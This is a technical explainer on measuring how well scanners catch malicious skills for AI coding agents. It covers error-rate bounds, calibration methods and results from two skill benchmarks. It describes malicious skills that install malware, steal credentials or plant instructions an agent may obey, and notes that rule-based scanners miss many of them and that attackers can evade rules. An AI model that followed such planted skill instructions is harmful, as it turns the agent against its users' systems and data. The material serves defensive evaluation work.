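The rule of three also applies to false positives. To show that a scanner's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a team needs 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 harmless skills with no false alarms. With one false alarm, it needs about 4,700. A scanner can easily fail this test by bad luck. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of scanning 3,000 harmless skills without a false alarm.

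The team can scan slightly more than 3,000 random skills from the registry and review only the flagged ones, since an unflagged skill can't be a false positive. The extra skills make up for the few malicious ones in the sample.

### From bands to probabilities

The simplest way to turn a score into a probability is to use the rate observed in its band. A skill that scores 70 gets 4%, and one that scores 90 gets 20%. For the lowest band, the team should report "below 3%" rather than zero. About 100 labels per band are enough for a rough figure. However, the method gives scores of 51 and 80 the same probability, but gives 80 and 81 very different ones.

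*Isotonic regression* uses the labels to choose where the steps go, assuming only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose the team sorts the 100 labelled skills in the 51–80 band by score and divides them into four groups of 25, which contain 1, 0, 2 and 1 malicious skills. The rates are 4%, 0%, 8% and 4%. The second rate is lower than the first, so the method merges those two groups into one with a rate of 2%. It merges the last two for the same reason, which gives 6%. The band now has two steps instead of one.

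The method starts with individual skills, so it can create many small steps based on very few malicious examples. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it needed about 1,000 labelled examples to match or beat Platt scaling, a simpler method. Their problems mostly had far more positive examples than a skill registry does, so 1,000 may be too few here.

*Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

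probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × score)))

If every skill in the example is given the middle score of its band (10, 35, 65 or 90), the best fit is roughly a = −7.4 and b = 0.067. The curve then gives probabilities of 0.1%, 0.6%, 4.5% and 20% that a skill in each band is malicious, and ten extra points roughly double the odds. Under the rule of ten cases per fitted number, fitting a and b requires about 20 malicious skills, and the team has 25.

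The curve's estimate of 0.1% for the lowest band would mean only about 36 missed skills, but that estimate comes mostly from the shape of the curve. If some attackers have found a way to trigger no rules, their skills will be in the lowest band and the curve will be wrong there.

To check the probabilities, the team needs new labels that it didn't use to fit the curve. A *reliability plot* shows the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical one, so a perfectly calibrated score lies on the diagonal. In numbers, a plot for 600 newly labelled skills might look like this:

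| Predicted | Labelled | Expected malicious | Found malicious | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6% | 200 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 4.5% | 200 | 9 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 11 | 11% |

The team can learn little from the first point, since zero in 100 is compatible with any rate up to 3%. The second point is above the diagonal and the third is below it, but chance could easily explain both. Chance is unlikely to explain the last point, because if the true rate were 20%, the team would find 11 or fewer malicious skills only about 1% of the time. The scanner is overestimating the risk of its highest-scoring skills, and the team should refit the curve.

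### Skills from other sources

A random sample from one registry shows how well the scanner works on that registry at that time. The rule writers have probably seen many of the same skills, or close copies of them, so a harder test uses skills from sources they haven't seen.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 public collections into one benchmark. Eleven of them supplied 8,414 malicious skills, but these contained only 7,539 distinct texts. The benchmark excludes 34 texts that were labelled malicious in some records and benign in others. One was a spreadsheet skill that appeared in four records, two labelled benign and two malicious, possibly because the labels described the test around the skill and not the skill itself. The final benchmark has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills.

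The team also grouped malicious skills with similar structure into 4,588 families. It then trained a text classifier on the words in each skill's main instruction file and tested it on three splits of the data. The first split was random. The second kept each family entirely in either the training or the test data. The third, a *source-disjoint* split, held back three whole collections for the test.

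| Split | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.5% | 9.4% | 10 |
| Separate families | 94.6% | 8.7% | 11 |
| Separate sources | 95.6% | 62.4% | 1.5 |

On unfamiliar sources, the classifier flagged most of the harmless skills. Recall barely changed, so a team that looked only at recall would have missed this. One harmless skill, for the website builder Wix, was in the test data of both the random split and the source-disjoint split. The classifier labeled the same text benign in the first and malicious in the second.

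The likely reason is that the benign data lacked variety. With the three test collections held back, about 97% of the remaining benign skills came from a single collection, SkillTrustBench. The classifier may have learned what that collection looks like instead of what benign skills have in common. The test collections are also unbalanced. One has 728 malicious skills and no benign ones, and another has 21 malicious and 455 benign, so the effect of a new source can't be separated from the effect of a different mix of malicious and benign skills.

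Part of the loss might be recoverable. The AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.809, which is still far better than guessing. Wang and colleagues didn't adjust the threshold for the new sources. A team with some local labels could do so, though this would lower recall.

They also tested three existing scanners with fixed rules:

| Scanner | Recall, all skills | False positive rate, all skills | Recall, held-out sources | False positive rate, held-out sources |
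|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 6.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 56.6% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% |

On the held-out sources, SkillFortify flagged benign skills twice as often as malicious ones. One of those sources was SkillFortify's own benchmark. Without it, the results were worse, with a recall of 16.7% and a false positive rate of 59.8%.

SkillSpector caught none of the 839 malicious skills. The published 95% interval for its recall is 0% to 0% because the researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling their results, and resampling results that contain no hits can never produce a hit. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4%.

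These recall figures don't apply to normal use of the scanners. Each scanner received only the skill's main instruction file, without its scripts, so rules for dangerous code had little to match. SkillSpector also ran without its language model. In Yang and colleagues' test, which left out the language model too, SkillSpector's recall was 52%.

### Attacks that ran

A label can also be wrong because the attack doesn't work. *MalSkillBench* checks for this by running its generated skills. A language model without safety training against such requests wrote 3,757 malicious skills, modelled on known malware and manipulative prompts. A coding agent then used each skill in a sandbox while other software recorded network connections, file access and new processes. If the intended behaviour didn't appear, the model could revise the skill up to three times, and 3,214 skills eventually passed.

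The evidence is strongest for attacks in code, which leave traces in the system's records. An attack made only of instructions may leave none, so another language model judged the agent's answer. It accepted the skill if the agent either obeyed the malicious instruction or recognised and refused it, which means that "verified" doesn't always mean the attack succeeded.

Two researchers checked 300 of the generated skills, 100 for each delivery method, and found no wrong labels. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the labels for each delivery method could be wrong, or about 39 of the 1,300 instruction-only attacks. The researchers saw the recorded evidence, which may have made them more likely to agree with the automatic verdict.

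The benchmark also includes 703 malicious skills from real registries, and the scanners performed very differently on these. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of them, compared with 21.6% of all the malicious skills. AI-Infra-Guard did worse on the real ones, catching 74.0% compared with 86.6% overall.

This is largely because the real skills were so similar. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of them, and 87% were designed to install malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware installers but only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials. The rule of three assumes independent examples, and 100 copies of one attack provide little more evidence than one copy, so a team that samples real attacks should count campaigns or authors as well as skills.

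The benign half consists of 4,000 popular skills that had passed ClawHub's security screening. VirusTotal was part of that screening for at least some of the time, so its low count of four false positives may overstate its accuracy. Wang and colleagues left all 4,000 skills out of their own benign set because the evidence that they were harmless was too weak.

### New skills and repeat tests

Neither benchmark separates older skills from newer ones. A team can do this on its own registry by freezing the rules, weights and threshold on a certain date and testing them on skills uploaded after that date. It should first remove exact copies of older skills. In their test on 140 skills, Truong-Le and colleagues similarly kept skills with identical files on the same side of the split.

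The test needs repeating when the registry changes, and after any change to the rules, the weights or a language model that the scanner uses. A shift in the share of skills in each score band is an early sign that the registry has changed, and spotting it takes no new labels. In the invented registry, 8% of skills score above 80. If 15% of next month's uploads do, attacks may have increased, or a popular new kind of harmless skill may be triggering the rules. Labelling fifty of the uploads in that band would probably show which.

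Band sizes won't reveal attackers who have learned to avoid the rules, because their skills end up among the thousands with low scores. The team should label some new skills from the lowest band every month, even when nothing seems to have changed. If it labels 50 a month and finds none malicious, the upper limit on the share of malicious skills in that band would fall to 0.5% after a year. But the monthly samples can be combined only if neither the scanner nor the attackers' methods have changed during that time.
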